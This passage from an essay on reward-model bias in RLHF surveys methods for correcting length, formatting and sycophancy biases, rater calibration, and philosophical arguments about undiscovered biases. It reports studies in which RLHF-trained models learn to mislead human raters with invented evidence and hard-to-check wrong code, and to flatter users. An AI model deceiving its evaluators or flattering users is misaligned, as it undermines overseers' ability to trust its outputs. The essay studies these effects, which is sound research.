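
Another term uses the Pearson correlation ρ, computed over a batch of answers. It is smallest when the quality head has no correlation with length and the length head has a perfect one:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

The remaining term is |W_Q · W_L|, where W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. It pushes the heads to rely on different features. The researchers also normalised the weights, because otherwise the model could have satisfied both added terms by setting all the quality head's weights to zero.

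The reward model needs the length head during training to account for the choices that length predicts, so that the quality head can account for the others. In reinforcement learning, the length head would only reward the language model for writing more, so developers discard it and use the quality head's reward, r_Q, alone.

Chen and colleagues supervise only the length head. The training data don't define quality, so the quality head learns whatever besides length helps to predict what raters choose. If raters also like flattery, the quality head will learn to reward it too.

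The researchers trained ODIN on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations. The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy in predicting raters' choices on new comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students compared answers from models trained with ODIN and models trained with an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. They preferred the answers from the ODIN-trained models when lengths were similar.

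However, the quality head still agreed with raters more often when they had preferred the longer answer (82.4% of the time) than when they had preferred the shorter one (45.4%). The second figure is below chance, though above the ordinary reward model's 39.3%. One possible explanation is that ODIN measures the correlation with length across answers to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores, so a model could bring this correlation down to zero by giving low scores to every answer to the prompts that attract long answers, and still favour the longer of any two answers to the same prompt. Another possible explanation is that the longer answers were often better.

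### When length carries merit

A feature causes approval if changing it alone changes which answers raters choose. It indicates merit if answers with more of it tend to be better. Repeated praise may cause approval without indicating merit. A list of reliable sources indicates merit, but it causes no approval if raters never look at it. Length is harder to classify because both useful detail and padding make an answer longer.

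Suppose that every answer contains some amount of useful detail, d, and some amount of padding, p. The two vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and only detail makes an answer better. Both take up space, and raters like detail twice as much as padding:

length = d + p

score = d + 0.5p

A developer who can see only the lengths and scores uses a regression to find out how much the score rises with length. The slope is the covariance of score and length divided by the variance of length, or 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 for each unit of length leaves

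d + 0.5p − 0.75(d + p) = 0.25d − 0.25p

The correction removes all of the score's correlation with length, but it also lowers the score's correlation with useful detail from 0.89 to 0.71. If detail and padding are normally distributed, the original score picks the more useful of two answers 85% of the time, and the corrected score picks it 75% of the time.

The regression overcorrects because longer answers have more padding, which raters overvalue, but also more detail, which they are right to value. It attributes both effects to length, so the corrected score penalizes padding as strongly as it rewards detail. An answer with average padding and two units more detail than average gets 0.5, while a less useful answer with one unit more detail and two units less padding than average gets 0.75.

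Subtracting only 0.5 for each unit of length would have left 0.5d, which ranks answers exactly by their useful detail. This score still has a correlation of 0.71 with length, because useful answers really are longer. A developer who keeps correcting until the correlation reaches zero will therefore subtract too much.

She can't tell from the lengths and scores where to stop. Suppose instead that quality has nothing to do with length, and that raters add 0.75 points to an answer's quality for each unit of length. If quality has a variance of 0.125 and everything is normally distributed, the lengths and scores look exactly as they did before. Subtracting 0.75 per unit of length is then the right correction and removes no merit. This is a small version of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which the same behaviour fits different combinations of values and biases.

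The developer could distinguish the two cases with an experiment that adds a unit of pure padding to an answer, changes nothing else, and measures how much the score rises. It would rise by 0.5 in the original case and by 0.75 in the alternative, which is the right amount to subtract in each case. The experiment finds this amount because it measures how much approval padding causes, whereas the regression measures how much approval tends to rise with length, whatever the cause. Real answers would be more complicated, since the effects of padding and detail may not simply add up, and somebody would still have to identify the padding.

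### Curves, mutual information and hidden factors

The worked example also assumes that scores rise with length in a straight line, as a fixed price per token does. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve instead. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. Then they train a small network that sees only the length of an answer and learns to produce numbers that correlate as closely as possible with the reward. The result is a curve f that describes how reward depends on length. Finally, they train the reward model further by minimising

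the usual loss + |ρ(r, f(length))|

so that it keeps predicting the raters' choices while its scores lose their correlation with the curve. During this last stage they switch between the two networks every eight steps, which lets the curve follow the reward model as it changes.

For answers of up to about 100 tokens, the reward rose almost in proportion to length. Beyond that, it levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. A per-token penalty that suits short answers would therefore penalize long ones too much.

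The table shows the percentage of new comparisons from Anthropic's data on which each of four reward models agreed with the raters. All four started from the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward model | All comparisons | Raters chose the longer answer | Raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 |
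| Fitted curve | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |

Zhao and colleagues argue that the seven points lost in the middle column don't mean worse judgement, because a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% there. That is true, but some of those longer answers presumably won because they were more useful, and the table doesn't show how many of those the corrected model now gets wrong. The language models trained afterwards provide better evidence. GPT-4 preferred the model trained with the fitted curve to its starting point 62.2% of the time after a statistical adjustment for length, compared with 58.6% for the one trained with the uncorrected reward model. The answers also shrank from 254 tokens to 174.

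The researchers themselves doubt that human preferences should be entirely independent of length. People often want thorough explanations, and some users ask for long answers. Bu and colleagues' 2025 method, which Zhao and colleagues describe briefly, therefore uses a "prompt analyzer" to adjust the reward according to the prompt.

Li and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. It is zero only if the two are completely independent, so it also detects curved relationships that a correlation can miss. Their reward model is meant to maximise

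I(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − λ I(predicted preference; bias)

where λ sets how much the correction counts. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large model, so the researchers use approximations. The approximation for the part on the left is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For the part on the right, a small classifier tries to work out from the reward model's internal features whether the chosen answer is the longer one, and the reward model learns to make those features less informative about it.

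The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, but this was the lowest of all the methods Li and colleagues compared. On the nine tests, the language model trained with this reward averaged 66.2%, against 62.8% for the baseline, and its answers on a separate test of open-ended requests shrank from 754 tokens to 679. As in the worked example, some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, because longer answers may really be better, but we can't tell how much from the correlation alone. Adding the same correction to DPO gave a better win rate and slightly shorter answers than Park and colleagues' length term.

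Their experiment on formatting is easier to interpret because the answers compared had identical content, so a preference for one could not reflect better content. The researchers added training pairs that contained the same answer twice, once plain and once in bold or as a list, and labelled the formatted version as better. Pairs with bold made up only 0.7% of the data and pairs with lists 1.4%. The uncorrected reward model then preferred bold versions 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With the correction, these figures fell to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, three of the corrected model's four scores rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points, but the fourth fell from 98.3% to 93.0%.

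Li and colleagues also tested a very simple kind of flattery. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of answers in some of the training pairs, more often before the better answer. When 40% of the pairs had the phrase, and it came before the better answer in 70% of those, the uncorrected model was right on 82.6% of test comparisons where the phrase came before the worse answer. The corrected model was right on 88.6%. A fixed phrase is much easier to label than the praise in the six-paragraph answer, which runs through the whole argument.

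Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that some of the hidden factors behind a text depend on a measurable stand-in for the bias, such as length, and that the others are independent of it. They try to recover the hidden factors and train the reward model only on the independent ones. They prove that a model can recover the information in the independent factors under certain conditions, mainly that changes in the stand-in affect every aspect of the factors that depend on it.

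The guarantee concerns statistical independence, not merit. The researchers define the "bias-free" factors as the largest set of factors independent of the stand-in. In the worked example, useful detail and padding both vary with length, so both would count as spurious, and a reward model trained on what was left would have no basis for its scores.

Their other theorem uses several raters instead of a stand-in for the bias. Each rater cares about some of the hidden factors, and the method recovers the factors they have in common. If one rater likes jokes, another likes headings, and both like accuracy, the method keeps accuracy. This works only if every rater cares about every good factor and no spurious factor appeals to all of them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor that influences everyone would be indistinguishable from a genuine one. If all raters enjoy praise, even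 a little, the method will treat praise as part of what people truly value.

The experiments cover only biases that the researchers could label. In one, they added "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers, then varied how often it accompanied correct answers in the tests. In the hardest test, their reward model was right 63% of the time and an ordinary one 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

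### Style controls in rankings

Public rankings can correct for style without changing how anyone trains a model. LMArena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to its users' votes, with a strength θ for each language model in place of a score for each answer. In 2024, it introduced a ranking with style control, which adds the differences in style between the two answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …)

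Each x is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the use of headings, lists and bold type. Each γ is the weight voters appear to give that feature. The regression estimates the models' strengths and these weights together. The ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates which model would win if both wrote in the same style.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.41 in the formula. If A's longer and more heavily formatted answers account for 0.30 of that lead, the remaining 0.11 means A would be expected to win only 53% of votes between answers in the same style.

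This improves on the simple regression in the worked example. The formula includes a strength for each model, so it doesn't attribute wins to length when better models also write more. But each model's answers vary in length, and some are longer because they contain more useful detail. The weight on length then includes voters' preference for detail, and correcting for it lowers the ranking of any model that is habitually thorough. The method also uses the same weight for all conversations, although a table that helps someone compare phones would be out of place in a reply to the daughter.

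AlpacaEval, an automated test, applies the same idea to an AI judge. GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The length-controlled version fits a regression to GPT-4's verdicts, with the difference in length as one term, and reports the win rate the regression predicts for answers of equal length. The 62.2% that Zhao and colleagues reported is a length-controlled win rate, and the unadjusted rate was 67.3%.

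Neither control changes the votes or verdicts. A developer who trains a model on LMArena's votes also gets the voters' taste for headings and bold type, and has to correct for it separately.

### A penalty for endorsing false claims

To avoid punishing justified agreement, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, subtract an amount λ from the reward only when an answer endorses a claim that is false. They also derive how large λ should be. With β as the weight on drift, as before,

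λ = max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the answers in which the starting model endorses the false claim, and m₀ is the same average over its other answers. The formula holds because ideal training multiplies the starting probability of every answer by e^(r/β), apart from a common factor. Endorsements therefore become more common if m₁ is greater than m₀, and λ is just large enough to cancel the increase.

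Suppose that the starting model endorses a false claim 40% of the time, that every endorsement scores 1.5 and every other answer 1.0, and that β is 0.5. Then m₁/m₀ is e, or about 2.72. Training would raise the endorsement rate to 64%. The formula gives a λ of 0.5, which removes the difference in score and keeps the rate at 40%.

When scores vary, the highest ones dominate both averages. A few very high-scoring endorsements can make endorsement more common after training, even if the typical endorsement scores lower than the typical correction. A penalty based on average scores would not account for this effect.

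Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction changes the trained model less, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, than any other that keeps endorsement from rising above its starting rate. In this precise sense it leaves the rest of the signal intact, but the rest includes other biases. The correction lowers the reward for every endorsement of the claim by the same amount, so the relative probabilities among endorsements don't change, nor do those among the other answers. Within each group, training still favours long or flattering answers as much as before. The correction also leaves in place whatever sycophancy the starting model had, so the model in the example still endorses the false claim 40% of the time.

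The researchers tested how often reward models score endorsing a user's mistake above correcting it. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy became more common on the questions where endorsements had scored higher and less common on the rest.

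Computing a separate λ for every question would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new questions, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ for all false claims. Both versions require a way to identify false claims and a way to detect when a response endorses them. Test questions come with known answers, but in ordinary conversation a user's view may show only in how she phrases a question, and a detector can easily fail to distinguish neutrality from mild endorsement. A model trained against such a detector may learn to exploit its errors.

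The researchers did not train a model with their penalty. They report that an earlier study by Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. They leave for future work whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of what raters value than a cruder one would.

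## Calibrated annotation and better conditions for raters

Length penalties, separate reward heads and style controls leave raters' choices unchanged but alter what developers infer from them. Developers can also try to improve the choices themselves. For the two answers about the father, they can train the raters beforehand, give them more time, or ask about honesty and kindness separately. If this works, developers have less bias to subtract later and are less likely to subtract something useful along with it. But someone, usually the developer, has to decide what good judging is.

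### Reference labels and agreement

Rater training typically consists of instructions, worked examples and a test. The test questions have reference labels, also called gold labels, which are answers that the developers or their chosen experts settled in advance. Developers can also mix such questions into the ordinary work to identify raters who have stopped paying attention. Reference labels can expose a bias that every rater has, as long as the people who wrote the labels don't share it.

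Without reference labels, developers often check whether raters agree with one another. Common measures of agreement have the form

(p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of cases on which raters agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. The result is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. A low value can point to carelessness, unclear instructions or a real dispute. A high value doesn't show that the raters are right, because a shared bias also makes them agree.

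Suppose raters comparing two plain answers each pick the better one 60% of the time. Two raters then agree on 52% of comparisons. If adding praise to the worse answer leads each rater to pick it 80% of the time, agreement rises to 68% while accuracy falls to 20%. Hiring more raters lowers accuracy further, since a majority vote of five picks the worse answer 94% of the time.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that confidence had a similar effect on crowdworkers asked to check answers for specific errors. Their ratings looked reliable on the usual quality checks. When the researchers inserted an answer to a different prompt, raters marked it down over 97% of the time, and the agreement score ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. The researchers then had language models write in different tones, and carefully checked a subset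 of the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The assertive tone produced the most errors of the three, but the crowdworkers found the fewest errors in it. Part of the gap may come from the researchers' use of the most common verdict among several raters, which could discard an error that only one rater caught. The researchers also concede that their own reference labels are not strictly unbiased. But anyone can check these factual labels against an encyclopaedia without relying on the researchers' judgment, which wouldn't be possible with a reference label for the daughter's question.

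### Separate scales and the halo effect

A single choice between two answers doesn't show why the rater made it. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, raters therefore score each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, on scales from 0 to 4. A developer can then build a reward from the separate scores and give verbosity no weight.

This works only if raters can judge each quality separately. Hosking and colleagues' experiment with misplaced answers also tested this. An answer to the wrong prompt is less relevant but no less accurate, and raters were told to judge facts regardless of the request. They nevertheless found more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence every other mark. In that case, an answer that a rater likes can also get a higher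 mark for correctness, and ignoring the verbosity scale won't remove that gain.

Asking about separate qualities can also change the overall preference. Raters who first checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. A developer may welcome this, but it means the questionnaire helps produce the preference it measures. Raters' beliefs about the AI can also affect their preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected raters' preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs.

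### Estimating each rater's errors

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how each rater errs without knowing any of the right answers. For each rater, it estimates the probability that she gives label l when the true label is k. It starts by guessing the true labels, for instance by majority vote. It then uses these guesses to estimate each rater's error rates, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

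When there are two possible labels, equally likely at the outset, a rater who is right with probability a adds log(a / (1 − a)) to the evidence for the label she chose. A rater who is right 90% of the time adds 2.20 and one who is right 60% adds 0.41, so one rater of the first kind outweighs five of the second who all disagree with her.

The method is good at finding raters who click at random or are much more lenient than their colleagues. But it assumes that raters err independently of one another once the true label is fixed. If most raters like flattery, the majority vote labels the flattering answers as better. The few raters who resist flattery then appear unreliable, and the method reduces their influence.

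More data of the same kind won't fix this. If a developer swaps "better" and "worse" in the estimated labels and reverses everyone's error rates to match, the result fits the raters' choices equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about preferences and biases is closely related. Developers usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming that raters are right more often than wrong, but a widespread bias puts that assumption in doubt. Reference labels can replace the assumption, but someone has to write them.

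### Asking the same rater again

A rater who contradicts herself may not have had a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets for such contradictions. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of prompts the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

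Removing inconsistent raters can change which prompts are judged harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They may have been more careful, but someone who rates nearly everything at 100 is also very consistent, so filtering for consistency could select for severity as well as care. The researchers leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

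Consistency checks also miss people who consistently answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can rate the daughter's two answers consistently and still disagree with each other. To detect this, a developer has to interview the raters or analyse how different groups use the scale.

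Asking raters for written reasons is a weak check, because a fluent explanation doesn't prove that its reasons produced the choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of answers and explain their choices. For four of each person's choices, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One praised a swapped answer as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet. Some participants may still have chosen for good reasons and then forgotten which text was which, since the page didn't show the other answer for comparison.

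Unreliable choices can also give a reward model biases that raters don't have. Wu trained reward models on data in which he had swapped some of the labels at random. Swapping 10% of them lowered accuracy by just 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. When he swapped half, the labels no longer held any information about what raters prefer, yet the correlation between reward and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

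### Answers that persuade raters

Training a model on human ratings can make its answers harder to rate, because it learns to produce whatever raters approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited experienced readers and programmers, trained them with practice examples and paid them more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, given the model's argument for one of them. The programmers had ten minutes to test a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers from a model before and after RLHF.

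| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on verdicts about such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but raters approved of their answers more often. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and made more coherent arguments for wrong answers. Incorrect programs were harder to read and passed the raters' own tests more often.

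These figures probably exaggerate what ordinary RLHF does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable for the model. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, a newer language model, full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose.

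They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism concerns how the persuasive answers came about. The raters in the original study did accept most of the wrong answers on the reading task after RLHF, despite having training, bonuses and a copy of the passage. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reported that over 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, while empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, vague wording and unverified claims became more common on a set of shopping tasks.

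### Feedback in hindsight

A shopper who has just heard that a television has the 8K screen she needs will probably rate the chatbot highly. She may change her mind when the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trace the problem to the prediction hidden in an immediate rating. In simplified form, the shopper rates the conversation by

immediate value = Σ b(s | answer) × U(s)

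where s is a way the world might be, U(s) is how good her purchase is in that case, and b(s | answer) is how likely she thinks it after reading the chatbot's answer. A chatbot can raise this value by changing what she believes. Hindsight replaces b with a probability P(s) that the answer didn't influence. If a television that meets her need is worth 1 and one that doesn't is worth −1, a lie that makes her 90% sure of the 8K screen produces an immediate value of 0.8. Once she learns the truth, the value is −1.

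Letting real people make bad purchases to collect training data would be expensive and ethically doubtful, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. One language model played the shopper, predicted what would happen after the decision, and judged the conversation in light of that prediction. The researchers trained one chatbot on this hindsight feedback and another on immediate feedback. Then 200 people each used one of the two chatbots to choose products with hidden features.

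| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The improvement was substantial and required no list of biases. However, the training feedback came from a simulated judge, and the human participants only tested the result.

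The method also needs an outcome that settles the question, as when a shopper finds out whether the television has an 8K screen. The daughter could find out whether "soon" calms her father, or whether he remembers the promise and becomes more distressed, and this might rightly change her mind. But she wouldn't learn whether the lie wronged him, even if it worked every afternoon for a year.

### Rubrics and the sign of a weight

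Written rubrics tell the judge what to look for. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, made an unusually detailed one. They started from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, a long statement of how Claude should behave, and used a Claude model to turn it into 329 separately scored items. Their experiments used 89 of these. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum:

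r(A) = w₁s₁(A) + w₂s₂(A) + …

Each s is the answer's score on one item, and each w is the item's weight. To estimate the weights, the researchers had a language model rank answers using the constitution as a guide, then found the weights that best predicted the rankings. They did this with three models, and each model also scored its own answers on the rubric. No human raters took part.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for one of the three models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, so its reward favoured sycophantic answers. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. An ordinary reward model could have had the same preference without anybody noticing, but here it was a single number that the researchers could change. When they raised the penalty on sycophancy and retrained the models, all three became much less likely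 to rate a text more highly because the user said they liked it.

The researchers also fitted a version with sign constraints, which allowed only zero or positive weights for items the rubric treats as desirable and only zero or negative weights for undesirable ones. They exempted two items about political argument. Within these limits, the rankings still determined how much each item counted, and the results were similar.

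Such a reward partly expresses the developers' judgement. Suppose human raters had supplied the rankings and, like Gemma, favoured sycophancy. With the constraint, the best-fitting weight would normally be zero, so the reward would be indifferent to sycophancy. The raters could have influenced how strongly the reward discourages sycophancy, but they could not have made the reward favour it. If the developers wanted a penalty in this case, they would have to add one themselves.

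Such a constraint can be reasonable. A surveyor who calculates a negative distance knows something went wrong without consulting the data again. If raters supply evidence about which answers are good, and developers already have strong grounds for thinking that sycophancy makes answers worse, the developers should use that knowledge. But the direction of the weight then comes from the developers' grounds. They can't cite the finished reward as evidence that people dislike sycophancy, because the constraint ruled out any other result.

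The choice of rubric items matters as much as their signs. Gaebler and colleagues added gender bias to some preference labels. Ordinary reward models passed much of it on to the trained models, while rubric-based ones passed on little, because no item recorded which gender an answer favoured. A rubric can also leave out merits. If raters liked the short answer about the father for its tact, but the rubric had no item for tact, the reward could capture it only through other items that tend to accompany it. The researchers warn that behaviour missing from the rubric cannot be directly controlled. They also write that neither constitutions nor preference data can settle whose values a model should reflect.

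### Rawls's considered judgements

Improving conditions for raters has a precedent in moral philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed testing principles of justice against our considered judgements, those in which our moral abilities are least likely to be distorted. He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The usual conditions for careful thought, such as time and relevant information, apply to moral questions too.

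Much preference data would not qualify. Three minutes is very little time to check a long passage, let alone to think about whether to deceive someone with dementia. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people discussed their own conflicts with a chatbot, so they had an obvious interest in hearing that they were right. A hired rater has no such stake in the daughter's case, but pay can create one. Wen and colleagues gave readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, which rewards care when the passage contains the answer. Paying raters to match a reference label on whether "soon" is wrong would reward them for guessing the designers' opinion.

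Using Rawls's conditions, a developer can discount a judgement without first deciding whether it is correct. For example, they can discard verdicts that raters reached in ten seconds, whichever answer the raters favoured. This avoids some of the problems with reference labels, although response time alone doesn't show whether a rater was thinking.

Rubrics fit Rawls's view less well. In an earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he also required that the judgements not result from consciously applying ethical principles. He wanted to use the judgements to test such principles, and a judgement that applies a principle can't test it. If raters prefer the short answer because the rubric tells them to penalise lies, their choices show that they can follow the rubric but provide no independent support for penalising lies.

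### Calibration and the designers' authority

Suppose 100 raters judge twenty dilemmas like the daughter's. Sixty nearly always put comfort first, and forty nearly always put honesty first. The designers' reference labels favour honesty in every case, and raters must match at least 75% of the labels to stay, so only the forty who favour honesty pass. The developer can then report that trained, reliable raters overwhelmingly prefer honesty, but with the opposite labels the same pool would have produced an equally strong majority for comfort.

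The agreement among the remaining raters is therefore also open to a debunking argument. They would have agreed whether or not the labels were right, so their agreement gives no further reason to believe the labels. They are in Coyne's extension role, so their choices have only the designers' moral authority. Training that changes the minds of the sixty instead of dismissing them has the same effect if it only teaches them to reproduce the labels.

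A developer can avoid much of this by calibrating raters only on cases where the standard doesn't depend on the designers' moral opinions. She could screen out raters who prefer padded copies of an answer or accept plainly false claims, and leave the rest free to disagree about the father, so that their verdicts on him are their own. But noticing padding is a modest skill, and it is only weak evidence that a rater judges well when honesty and kindness conflict.

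She could also have carers with long experience of dementia write the labels. That may well improve the signal, because they know things about patients that she doesn't. The improvement then comes from the carers' knowledge, which the raters apply to more cases than the carers have time for.

Designers can also change a reference label if careful raters keep rejecting it and give good reasons. Rawls thought that principles and considered judgements should correct each other in this way until they fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Raters whose objections can change the labels are doing more than copying them. But as long as the designers alone decide which objections are good enough, the raters can only advise them.

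## Whether unidentified biases keep the doubt alive

Premise 3 is that no comparably serious distorting influence remains once developers have removed the known biases. Nobody can check this bias by bias, because it concerns influences nobody has yet named or measured. The case against it therefore relies on the history of the known biases.

### The induction from past discoveries

Developers have often discovered biases late. The slight preference for length in Park and colleagues' data looked harmless until training amplified it. OpenAI launched its flattering version of GPT-4o before it understood the problem. When Movva and colleagues searched without a list of suspects, they found dozens of points' worth of influence in places that no length penalty would touch, such as refusals and headings. These cases suggest an inductive argument:

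1. In the past, developers corrected for the biases they knew about, or saw none that seemed worth correcting.
2. Serious biases that they had not measured repeatedly turned out to remain.
3. Nothing makes the present an exception.

Therefore a serious unmeasured bias probably remains now.

The record behind this argument is short and probably skewed. Researchers who find a new bias publish it, while those who look and find nothing often don't, which makes biases seem more common than they are. Large biases may still remain, though, because the ones researchers have found are also the easiest to measure. A program can count words and headings in a second, but it would have much more trouble detecting that raters who feel guilty about their own parents prefer whichever answer excuses the daughter.

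### Laudan and Stanford

Philosophers of science call a similar argument the pessimistic induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces it to a public quarrel in Paris in the 1890s over whether science was bankrupt. Tolstoy, for example, argued that later generations would see some of his century's science much as his contemporaries saw medieval scholasticism. Larry Laudan gave the best-known modern version in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He argued that many past theories made successful predictions and still turned out to be false, so the success of our current theories is a poor reason to think they are true.

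A reward model succeeds when it predicts raters' choices, and earlier reward models did this quite well while rewarding padded answers. Accurate predictions on new comparisons are therefore little evidence that a corrected model has no other bias.

The comparison with science holds less well when we ask how much each discovery overturned. Even in science, a new theory rarely discarded everything in the old one. The mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out that Fresnel's equations for reflected light survived in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, although with a completely different interpretation. Corrections to preference data usually preserve more than that. When Chen and colleagues removed almost all of the correlation between reward and length, their model's accuracy in predicting raters fell by less than one percentage point. Most of what explained the raters' choices remained, although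 some of it may have been other biases.

The same history can also be read optimistically. In 1823, two scientists wrote that they were almost certain nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood. Forty years later, others had isolated haemoglobin. The physiologist Charles Richet used this case to argue that past failures are no reason to expect permanent failure. Likewise, each known bias was found by a successful search. Which reading is better depends on whether new searches keep finding biases as large as the old ones. The GPT-4o episode is discouraging because sycophancy was already a known problem.

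The philosopher Kyle Stanford's argument is closer to premise 3, because it concerns explanations that nobody has thought of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he accepts that our present theories have better support than any rivals scientists have developed. But he worries that the existing evidence probably always supports some serious rival that nobody has conceived about equally well, and he thinks the history of science provides evidence for this.

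Stanford excludes rival hypotheses that anyone could generate mechanically, such as the hypothesis that powerful beings manipulate our experience to make a theory look true. These cast doubt on every belief equally, so they raise no special problem for science. The hypothesis that a rater always picks the answer she values least, from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, is a rival of this sort. Doubt about the corrected signal has to come from something more realistic, such as an ordinary human taste that favours the short answer about the father.

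Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, would ask what that taste is. "Give us a rival explanation," he writes, "and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Stanford replies that repeated failures to think of serious rivals are already evidence that we are missing some now.

This reply is weaker for preference data, because developers have mostly failed to measure biases people already knew about. Flattery, for example, was familiar long before chatbots, and OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged it, but no deployment test tracked it. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* presents Stanford's conclusion as concerning the most fundamental areas of science, where current scientists may be unable to imagine the correct description of reality. The tastes of people who compare chatbot answers are probably easier to imagine. A developer could list a few hundred plausible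 ones and test for each, though the work would be tedious.

An induction from past mistakes can also prove too much. Mizrahi argues in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* that if Stanford's induction works, a parallel induction on the history of philosophy shows that antirealism about science isn't worthy of belief either. Developers have made mistakes about what counts as a bias, for instance by penalising all length when some of it was useful detail. If a record of mistakes were enough to discredit the whole corrected signal, it would similarly discredit the list of biases from which the induction starts.

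### Vavova on possible and probable error

The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, truths of meaning and truths of fact), while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he seemed to hold his view because of where he had studied.

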